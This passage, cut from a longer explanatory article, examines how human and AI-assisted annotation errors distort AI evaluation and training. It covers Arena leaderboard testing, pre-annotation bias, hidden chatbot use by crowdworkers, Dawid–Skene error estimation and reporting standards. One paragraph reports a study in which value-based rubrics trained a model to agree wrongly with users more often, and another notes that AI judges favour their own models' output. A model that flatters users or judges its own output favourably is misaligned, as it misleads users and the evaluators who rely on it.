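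The stronger model in each pair won the same share of the decisive votes throughout 2024, even though annotators' judgments of whether either response was good enough changed. A developer who combines "acceptable" labels from different years would therefore be mixing different standards, and could mistake a rise in annotators' expectations for a decline in the model.

### The dispute over private testing

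Companies can test versions of a model on Arena before choosing one to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that this favours large companies, which tested many versions privately and published only the best score. In its simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points.

Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, and that this advantage fades as new votes arrive after release. It also said that any company may test as many versions as its capacity allows.

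The two estimates differ mainly because they are based on different spreads of scores. On average, the best of ten scores from a bell curve is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Two identical copies of a model in the researchers' experiment scored 1,069 and 1,054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. With that much noise, the luckiest of ten identical versions would gain some 15 to 20 points. A gain of 100 points requires versions whose scores differ by far more than noise, so voters must prefer some versions to others.

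So Arena is probably right that luck adds little to a score in the long run, but the complaint about fairness remains. A company that can try dozens of versions can find the one that best suits voters' tastes, including their taste for length and confidence. The developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response didn't address discarded scores, which would show the public how consistently a company builds good models. Arena has since said that if a company tests more than ten versions at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until the released model collects 2,000 new votes.

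### Why noisy comparisons still work

Despite these problems, training on preference comparisons has produced large gains. OpenAI's 2022 annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, yet people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Annotators who had supplied none of the training data preferred the InstructGPT models about as strongly as those who had, so the models hadn't merely learned the quirks of the annotators who trained them.

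Using human preference to show that training on human preference works is circular. If annotators overrate confident answers when labelling the training data, they will also overrate them in the test. OpenAI also asked a narrower question, whether answers invented information that wasn't in the text supplied by the user. InstructGPT did this in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. People made these judgements too, but they could check the answers against the text.

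Much of the success probably comes from random labelling errors cancelling out, which can make a reward model more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. Accuracy measured against human labels wouldn't show this. In the example where A is the better response and gets 68% of the recorded votes, a reward model that always favours A matches only 68% of the labels on such pairs.

The early models also had large, obvious faults, such as ignoring the request, which annotators could spot even in a hurry. Preference data probably helped most where the better answer was clear, and it is probably a weaker guide now that most of the remaining faults take an expert an hour to find.

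### AI judges and written rubrics

One response is to let an AI model make the comparisons, which is faster and much cheaper. AI judges often agree with the average crowdworker score more closely than individual crowdworkers do. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 chatbot answers, with about five people rating each. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with their average score more closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58) than a typical crowdworker agreed with the average of the others (0.32). The comparison slightly favours o3, because its scores were compared with an average of about five people's, which is less noisy than the average of about four used for each crowdworker.

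*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that, across texts from 14 published papers, AI models agreed with human coders more than crowdworkers did. Average agreement was low for both, at 0.33 for AI models and 0.20 for crowdworkers.

AI judges agree less with professionals. GDPval's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Agreement was lowest on work from OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues, who developed GDPval, still recommend human experts for grading.

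High agreement with people is also not always good. An AI judge that perfectly predicted crowdworkers' average rating would reproduce their tendency to trust confident answers, without the random error that might have made someone suspicious of the ratings.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as "gives the correct dose" or "mentions the interaction with alcohol", meant to make the judgement more specific. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. This can stop a pleasant tone from outweighing a wrong dose, provided the judge can check the dose. Using a rubric shifts part of the human judgement from choosing answers to choosing criteria, and a mistake in the criteria affects every answer graded with them.

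Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could encourage sycophancy. From thousands of values, they chose 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values wrongly agreed with users 3 percentage points more often than models trained to suppress them. Values picked at random sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it. The effect was modest, and the study used one small model and values chosen to produce it, but the result shows that replacing annotators with a rubric doesn't by itself remove the reward for agreement.

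GDPval's results show how a single preference can hide differences that a rubric could score separately. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, with experts rating its work as good as or better than a professional's on 47.6% of tasks. It stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. A law firm and a design studio could reasonably weigh these strengths differently, so neither could choose a model from the win rate alone.

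## Labels that people give after seeing an AI's suggestion

Many developers have a model propose a label for each item and a person confirm or change it, a workflow that researchers call pre-annotation. It appeals to developers who want to save money and time, since checking a label seems quicker than choosing one from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias in the Loop* that it can turn weeks of annotation into days.

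In face matching, people often adopted the software's answer whether it was right or wrong. If annotators do the same, the model's mistakes become part of the reference labels. Toolmakers who know about this problem don't always measure it. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a dataset on the risk of bias in clinical trials, which experts built by reviewing a model's output. Its makers say they can't rule out that seeing the output influenced the experts, and they leave measuring the effect to later work.

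### The same task with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how an AI's suggestions affect the labels people give, in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and Covid-19. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one as plain text, one as text that named AI as the source, and one as options already highlighted on the screen.

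Groups given GPT-4's suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds for unaided workers. Some of the extra time was probably spent on a question that only the assisted groups had to answer, about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the hidden comprehension questions about as often as unaided workers.

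Of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, a majority of workers chose 40% in the unaided group and 81 to 87% in the assisted groups. All five workers chose 8% of the suggested labels when unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Measured by agreement, the assisted labels would look more reliable, but the workers agreed more because they had all seen the same suggestion.

The change in labels could also affect what a researcher concludes from the conversations. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw suggestions as plain text found 19.

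It's hard to say which labels were better, because the task is subjective and GPT-4's suggestions may have included things that the unaided workers missed. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts might resist suggestions more than crowd workers do. Even if the assisted labels were better, they would not be a fair test of GPT-4.

### Scoring a model on labels it suggested

Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. In the same test with Llama 3.1 and its own suggestions, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, again with no change in the model's answers.

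Suppose a model labels 100 yes/no items and is right on 80. Annotators who don't see the model's labels are right on 90, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. The model and the annotators agree on 74 items, 72 where both are right and 2 where both are wrong, so the model scores 74% against the annotators' labels. On the other 26 items, the annotators are right 18 times and the model 8 times.

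Now suppose the annotators see the model's label first and adopt it on half of the items where they would have disagreed with it, whether it is right or wrong. They copy 9 of the model's mistakes and correct 4 of their own, so their labels are right on 85 items instead of 90. But the model now matches 87 of their labels, which raises its score by 13 points.

The same change hurts a rival model that made no suggestions, even if it is more accurate and its errors are independent of the others':

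| | True accuracy | Score against unassisted labels | Score against assisted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that made the suggestions | 80% | 74% | 87% |
| Rival model | 85% | 78% | 74.5% |

The unassisted labels rank the two models correctly, but the assisted labels reverse the order. The problem would nearly disappear if the annotators accepted every right suggestion and no wrong ones. Then 98 of the labels would be right, and the first model would score 82%, two points too high because it shared two mistakes with the annotators.

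Suggestions can also influence professionals without changing how a test ranks systems. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of grading search results in TREC, a long-running evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For some queries, the institute's assessors graded passages unaided. For others, GPT-4o first removed the passages it considered irrelevant, which left the assessors about 40% fewer to read, and they then edited its grades for the rest.

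For each query, Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the search systems once by the assessors' grades and once by GPT-4o's. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.55 when the assessors worked unaided and 0.72 when they edited GPT-4o's grades. When GPT-4o only removed passages and the assessors never saw its grades, the correlation was 0.62, so removing passages accounts for part of the rise. However, when the systems were ranked by their average scores over all queries, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.89 under all three methods. Each method covered a different set of about 30 queries, so small differences between them mean little. The circularity is also less direct than in the study by Schroeder and colleagues, because the grades were used to score search systems and not GPT-4o itself.

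### What makes people correct a suggestion

Beck and colleagues studied when reviewers object to a wrong suggestion. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They varied three things at random:

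- **Effort.** Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to reject it.
- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- **Money.** Half of the participants could earn a bonus of 75 pence by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

Only the effort required to disagree made a clear difference. In the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, people who had to enter a value when they disagreed rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). The direction of their mistakes still matters for a reference set, because extra work for disagreeing biases the labels towards the model's suggestions.

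Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or ethnicity. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, while those who liked it accepted more wrong figures. But more than half of the suggestions in the scored tables were wrong, which gave sceptics an unusual advantage. Sceptics also tended to reject more correct figures, and when a model is right 95% of the time, that could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

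The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, they caught only 31%. As models improve, misread digits will presumably become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be the kind that reviewers miss. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway.

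### When suggestions improve labels

In the worked example, annotators who indiscriminately adopted half of the model's labels that conflicted with their own ended up halfway between their own accuracy and the model's. Their accuracy fell because the model was less accurate than they were. If the model had been right on 96 items, the same habit would have raised their accuracy from 90% to 93%. Suggestions can therefore help when the model is more accurate than the annotators, or when annotators can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

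Both conditions seem to have held in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court may grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, if the claim meets certain requirements. The AI assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who used it accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct recommendations improved their accuracy more than its wrong ones reduced it. On most requirements, they did better than the assistant alone.

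Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had an AI system check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They kept the system's verdict where it was confident and gave people the 280 sentences where it was least sure. People were more accurate than the system on those 280 sentences.

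On those sentences, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. This rose to 73.3% when they saw the web searches and quotations that the system had found, but not its verdict. Adding the system's reasoning and verdict removed the gain. Raters then did better than unaided raters where the verdict was right and worse where it was wrong. When several raters saw the evidence and voted on each uncertain sentence, the whole procedure was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the system alone.

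In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice and were more accurate unaided, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Showing them the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone. A developer who finds that a form of assistance helps new annotators would have to test it again once those annotators have more experience.

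### Machine answers sold as human ones

Annotators can also consult a chatbot without telling the developer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise a text. Using keystroke records and a program that classified the finished summaries, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at around 30%. Asking workers not to use such models, or disabling copy and paste to make it harder, cut use by about half.

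More recent figures depend heavily on which website the workers are recruited from. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two websites. Judging by copying, pasting and participants' own admissions, 8% of responses on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk involved a language model. Each group had only about 50 people, and two in five of those on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may account for much of the 84%.

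Attempts to stop workers from using AI had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use it and flagged none of them for doing so, compared with four people earlier, though that difference could be chance. With pasting disabled on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of workers still seemed to use an AI model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

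All of these studies concern written answers. Their methods could easily miss someone who asks a chatbot which label to choose and then clicks it, because that person pastes nothing into the form. Xu and Malkin found a hint that people may not use chatbots for multiple-choice questions. Suspected chatbot users did worse than others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% right, compared with 91%), although the leading chatbots answered it correctly, so these people had probably clicked without reading. How many multiple-choice labels come from chatbots is largely unknown.

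Annotators who copy a chatbot's answers can corrupt a majority vote even when they are in the minority. Suppose two of five annotators answering yes/no questions copy the same chatbot, and the other three are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the chatbot is wrong, a single mistake among the other three makes the majority label wrong, which happens on about 27% of those items. A developer who then tests the chatbot on these labels, unaware that it helped produce them, gets an inflated score.

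### Keeping the label independent

The most direct safeguard, supported by several experiments, is to record a person's own judgement before showing the suggestion. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people in Spain judged the guilt of defendants in invented criminal cases, with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy more when people saw it before judging than when they saw it afterwards. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) also found that making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice, though people tended to prefer the designs that helped them less.

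The drawback of having people answer first is that they then neglect good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants who read X-rays before seeing the AI's findings rarely changed their minds when the two differed. This matters less for annotation than for treating a patient, because a developer can keep both answers, using the first to test the model and the second, if it proves more accurate, to train it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text in several languages, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. The model sometimes found examples they had overlooked. But annotators who see its answer after every item may gradually learn its labeling patterns, so it seems safer to reveal the answers at the end of a batch.

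Another idea is to show raters two conflicting suggestions, as *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does for historical documents, but the evidence for this is modest. Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a debate between two AI arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't make raters more accurate.

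Developers can also make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a tool for testing AI applications, reviewers see a model's proposed label but must choose one from the full list instead of clicking "approve". The findings on effort from Beck and colleagues suggest this should help, though Beck and colleagues didn't test this design. They recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

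Planting false suggestions among the real ones can measure how many errors reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues showed in an experiment that this works, and they propose spreading such items throughout a task. It is less clear whether planted errors also make reviewers more careful, since three wrong suggestions at the start had no lasting effect on their participants. The planted errors would also have to be about as rare and as subtle as the model's real ones, because people miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare.

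Testing an AI system against a separate set of labels made without suggestions keeps the suggestions from biasing the test. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, the unaided group's labels revealed the inflated scores. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, used a small unassisted sample to measure how much a proposed category influenced people labelling objects in photographs. The proposals came from earlier annotators rather than a model, but the problem is the same. This influence was evident in a dataset of everyday photographs and weak or absent in one of street scenes, so a developer can't assume that a figure from one dataset applies to another.

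Such a set can be small. In the worked example, 200 items labelled without suggestions would put the model's score at 74%, plus or minus about six points, which is enough to show that 87% is too high.

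## Estimating and correcting annotation error

A small set of independent labels can show that a score is inflated, but the people who supply those labels make mistakes too. Statistical methods can estimate how many and correct some of them, provided the annotators don't all make the same mistakes.

### Combining several people's labels

Suppose annotators answer yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), so it is right 89.6% of the time. A vote of five is right 94.2% of the time and a vote of seven 96.7%, so each extra pair of annotators adds less than the pair before.

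Shared errors reduce the gain from majority voting, and eliminate it if annotators share all their mistakes. If each annotator mislabels 20% of items, and half of those mistakes fall on items that everybody misreads, the vote gets that 10% of items wrong. A vote of five is then right only 89.0% of the time, and adding annotators cannot raise that above 90%. Shared errors may explain why the averaged face judgements of ten students were still less accurate than a typical examiner's.

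A plain majority vote also ignores differences in annotators' accuracy. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, their majority vote is right 85.5% of the time, so the best annotator would do better alone. If errors are independent and the two possible labels are equally common, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The first annotator gets a weight of 2.94 and the others get 0.62 each, so the two together could never outvote the first. But setting these weights requires knowing each annotator's accuracy, which normally requires the true labels.

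### Estimating error rates without the true labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were thinking of patient records, where the "true" entry is often unavailable. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
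2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label to items of each true category. The resulting table is the annotator's confusion matrix. Also count how common each category is.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item. An annotator who seems reliable now counts for more.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

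Unlike an overall accuracy score, a confusion matrix distinguishes an annotator who misses a lot of spam from one who labels too many messages as spam. The algorithm can then discount the second annotator's "spam" labels while still trusting their "not spam" labels.

Suppose annotators A, B and C label 100 comments as toxic or not. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the two labels are equally common and each annotator is equally accurate on both. All three agree on 45 comments. A disagrees with the other two on 13, B on 21, and C on 21.

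Of the 100 comments, A agrees with the majority on 87, and B and C on 79 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 87%, 79% and 79%. On the 13 comments where A stands alone, either A is right and both others are wrong, with a relative likelihood of 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038, or A is wrong and both others are right, with 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081. That gives A a 32% chance of being right, so the algorithm credits A with 32% of a correct answer on each of these comments, and B and C with 68% each. It does the same for the other 87 comments, then recalculates everyone's accuracy.

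| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 79.0% | 32% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 74.4% | 41% |
| 7 | 86.6% | 71.4% | 51% |
| Final | 90.0% | 70.0% | 62% |

By the seventh round, A's opinion outweighs those of B and C combined. The evidence for this was in the pattern of agreement all along. B and C agree with each other on only 58 comments, but each of them agrees with A on 66, which is hard to explain unless A is better than they are. If the model's assumptions hold, the final labels are right on about 90 comments and the majority vote on about 87. The first few rounds barely moved A's estimate, and Dawid and Skene themselves call the method "slow but sure". (With only 100 real comments, all of these figures would also be quite imprecise.)

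### When most annotators share a mistake

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 comments are sarcastic. A understands them, B and C take them literally, and all three label the other 80 correctly. The majority vote follows B and C on the sarcastic comments, so the first accuracy estimates are 100% for B and C and 80% for A. Because B and C appear to make no errors, the algorithm assigns zero probability to A being right when the other two disagree with A, and the estimates stay at their first values. The true accuracies are the reverse, 100% for A and 80% for B and C.

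More comments of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The algorithm treats agreement as evidence of skill, which is reasonable only if people have no other reason to agree. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists the assumptions: annotators behave the same way throughout, their errors are independent given the true label, and their answers depend on an item only through its true label. Sarcasm violates the last two, as does any item that is harder than others in its category. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplified version of reality but says it has proved very useful, which seems fair for tasks where most mistakes are slips.

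Chew and colleagues describe a later model, GLAD, that also estimates how difficult each item is. This helps when annotators disagree about an item, but it can't help much when an item misleads nearly all of them, because their agreement makes the item look easy.

Items with known labels offer better protection. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene algorithm to combine labels from two language models, and took its starting estimates from 400 items that people had labelled. Known labels are nearly essential with only two annotators, because their disagreement rate doesn't show which of them is better. But known labels used only for the starting estimates can lose their influence in later rounds, so holding them fixed throughout would be safer. In the sarcasm example, a random sample of 25 comments with known labels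 would include about five that B and C got wrong, enough to show that neither is perfect.

### Correcting an error rate with items of known truth

Known labels can also correct an estimate of how many labels in a dataset are wrong. Suppose a checker goes through a sample and rejects some labels. The checker wrongly rejects a share f<sub>w</sub> of the correct labels and wrongly accepts a share f<sub>c</sub> of the wrong ones. If *p* is the true share of wrong labels, the checker will reject

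observed share = *p*(1 − f<sub>c</sub>) + (1 − *p*)f<sub>w</sub>.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed share − f<sub>w</sub>) / (1 − f<sub>w</sub> − f<sub>c</sub>).

To measure f<sub>w</sub> and f<sub>c</sub>, a researcher hides control items whose labels are known to be correct or wrong among the others, as Guo did with the volunteer who checked hard image tests. That volunteer rejected none of 15 correct labels, so f<sub>w</sub> was 0, and accepted 4 of 14 wrong ones, so f<sub>c</sub> was 0.29. Such a checker catches only 71% of wrong labels, so if they reject 20% of the labels in a dataset, the corrected estimate of the share that are wrong is 0.20 / 0.71, or 28%.

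Missing 4 of 14 controls gives only a very rough measurement of the checker's miss rate. A checker with a true miss rate anywhere from about 12% to 55% could easily produce that result, and over that range the corrected estimate runs from 23% to 44%. With ten times as many controls and the same proportion missed, the corrected estimate would range from 26% to 32%.

The rate at which a checker wrongly rejects correct labels, f<sub>w</sub>, can matter even more. A checker who rejects 10% of correct labels still has a one-in-five chance of getting through 15 of them without a mistake. If f<sub>w</sub> were really 0.10, the corrected estimate would be 16% instead of 28%. Even a low f<sub>w</sub> matters in a fairly clean dataset. If 3% of labels are wrong, a checker who rejects 2% of correct labels will raise almost two false alarms for every three wrong labels.

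The control items also have to resemble the items under study. Guo tested this on 323 images, 32.4% of which were already known to have wrong labels. Two AI judges checked the images, and Guo corrected their verdicts using the judges' error rates on other sets of ImageNet images, with the same judges and formula each time. Error rates from randomly chosen images gave an estimate of 32.4% wrong labels, but those from two sets of images that models had failed gave 5.8% and 14.1%.

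Even a good correction only estimates how many labels are wrong. Someone still has to find the wrong labels to fix them, for instance by checking items where a model's prediction differs from the label.

### Separating the sources of error

An error rate also doesn't show why people err, which a developer needs to know in order to spend money on the right remedy. The measurement framework of Chew and colleagues, which splits labelling error into item difficulty, annotator tendency and momentary noise, can help here. In statistical form,

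log-odds of an error = average + item difficulty + annotator tendency + occasion.

Estimating the components of annotation error requires several people to label the same items, each more than once. Without these repeated labels, researchers cannot tell whether an error came from a difficult item, an error-prone annotator, or a momentary lapse.

Few datasets have this structure, but VariErr comes close. Its four annotators explained their answers to 500 inference questions and later reviewed the explanations. Chew and colleagues first counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. The typical chance of an error was about 18%. It rose to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average, and 22% for an occasion one standard deviation worse than average. Item difficulty therefore mattered most,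 though four annotators and two rounds give only a rough idea of how much annotators and occasions vary.

Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. That association is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations, and any item on which people differ will have labels that depart from the consensus. Features of the text itself, such as sentence length and shared words, explained almost nothing.

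The results changed when the standard was each annotator's own later verdict, so that an error meant rejecting an explanation they had written themselves. The rate of these errors hardly varied between items, but an annotator one standard deviation above average had more than three times the usual odds of making one. Chew and colleagues conclude that for this task it makes more sense to think of several individual truths than of one shared truth. Their evidence looks more mixed, because when annotators judged explanations in general, including each other's, acceptance varied almost as much between items as between judges. They also acknowledge that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

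The practical advice depends less on that question. Where disagreement comes mostly from difficult items, they suggest clearer instructions and less ambiguous items. Where it comes from consistent differences between annotators, they suggest calibration tasks, repeated labels and keeping the disagreement in the dataset. A developer could find out which case applies, at modest extra cost, by having the same annotators label the same items and label some of them more than once.

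### How many people should label each item

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could have 1,000 items labelled once or 100 items labelled ten times. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to find out which is better for comparing two AI models.

The researchers fitted statistical distributions to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. From these they generated artificial ratings and the answers of two artificial models. Model A answered just as the human population would, and model B was a slightly distorted version of A, so a good test should find A better. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, divided in many ways, and looked for the smallest total at which the difference between the models became statistically significant.

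They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer with the human majority's answer. Total variation compares the full distributions of model and human answers. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model calls it toxic in 90% of its answers, the majorities match but the total variation is 0.3.

| Ratings | Budget for accuracy | Raters per item | Budget for total variation | Raters per item |
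|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two raters per item were best for majority-vote accuracy, except when there were twelve possible answers. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, model A came out ahead 86% of the time with one rating per item, but only 23% of the time with 250 ratings per item, which left just ten items. The artificial models also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so voting filtered out model B's distortions along with the noise in the human ratings.

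Scoring by total variation worked best with many more raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that capturing the range of opinion takes more than ten raters per item, while common practice is one to five. Five people are too few to show whether a population is split 60/40 or 80/20. On every dataset, about 1,000 ratings in total were enough for at least one scoring method.

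The exact numbers deserve caution. The best designs for total variation had only one to eight items (the table's budgets divided by the raters per item). So few items can work in a simulation where one model is a distorted copy of the other, but a real model may fail only on sarcasm, and eight comments might include none. The paper's other measure of reliability also points to fewer raters, since at the same budgets the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item. Pandita and colleagues say they couldn't afford to collect new ratings to check their results and didn't explore other kinds of noise.

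*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports using fewer raters when the aim is to rank systems. For the same budget, rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents. The paper compared only one rating with two, so it doesn't contradict the finding about total variation.

The simulation also treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Real raters label many items and carry their habits from one to the next, so five people who each label 1,000 comments provide far fewer than 5,000 independent opinions. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings. In the toxicity data, the same raters had labelled batches of 20 comments. Keeping those batches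 together when resampling raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500, though the fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tested only a few budget sizes. One rater per item remained best for accuracy, but the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for a measure of the full distribution.

For a factual task with few possible answers, labelling more items once each is usually the better way to compare models. But a test with one label per item contains every mistake its annotators made, and those mistakes matter a great deal once the best models are nearly perfect.

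### How often researchers describe their annotators

These methods are useful only to readers who know how the labels were produced. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 computational linguistics conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer texts written by AI. It checks each paper for 20 pieces of information and gives credit for any mention, however brief.

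| Information | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that annotators judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | 31% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% |
| Standard errors or confidence intervals | 10% |
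| Calculation of how many items the study needed | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20. Not all of them apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expect a paper to report about 15 or 16, and only five papers reported more than 13. Most studies were also small. The median was three annotators and 170 items among papers that gave these figures.

A reader can't tell a careful study from a careless one if neither describes what it did. A missing detail doesn't mean the work was poor, since some researchers may have left it out to save space. But these omissions matter more as researchers increasingly use human ratings to decide whether an AI judge is trustworthy. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human ratings this way.

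An earlier survey, *LongEval* (2023), found that 12 of 44 papers on summaries of long texts reported agreement between annotators and only 2 released the raw human ratings. The two surveys cover different kinds of paper, so the rise from 27% to 46% in the share of papers reporting agreement may not be a real improvement.

The 2026 percentages also come from human annotation. In a trial on five papers, the three annotators who assisted the two lead authors matched the leads' agreed answers on an average of 81% of yes/no questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, so small differences between rows of the table mean little. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own study as a template for others, but it gives these figures as 73% and 0.54. Even a paper about careful reporting contains this slip, so a standard form would probably help everyone.

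### What a dataset's report should state

The template covers what people labelled, how many items there were, who the annotators were, how they trained, how well they agreed and where to find the instructions. The problems with human labels call for somewhat more than that. A report on a labelled dataset should state:

- what the label is meant to capture, with the full instructions and the options on the screen, and whether annotators could see a model's suggestion or each other's answers;
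- how many annotators there were, how the developer recruited, tested and paid them, and how long they spent on an item;
- how many people labelled each item, and whether the final label came from a vote, an average, a statistical model or adjudication;
- raw agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient, calculated from independent labels before any discussion, with the number of items;
- how often annotators accepted wrong labels and rejected right ones on control items, with the number of controls and separate figures for any group of items likely to be harder;
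- how the developer looked for remaining errors, including the result of checking a random sample of labels that nobody and no model had disputed;
- every individual label, with an anonymous code that stays the same for each annotator across the whole dataset.

The last item takes almost no effort to provide, because the developer already has the data. Other researchers can use it to run the Dawid–Skene algorithm, look for annotators who share a habit, or replace the majority vote with a different rule, none of which they can do with only the final labels.
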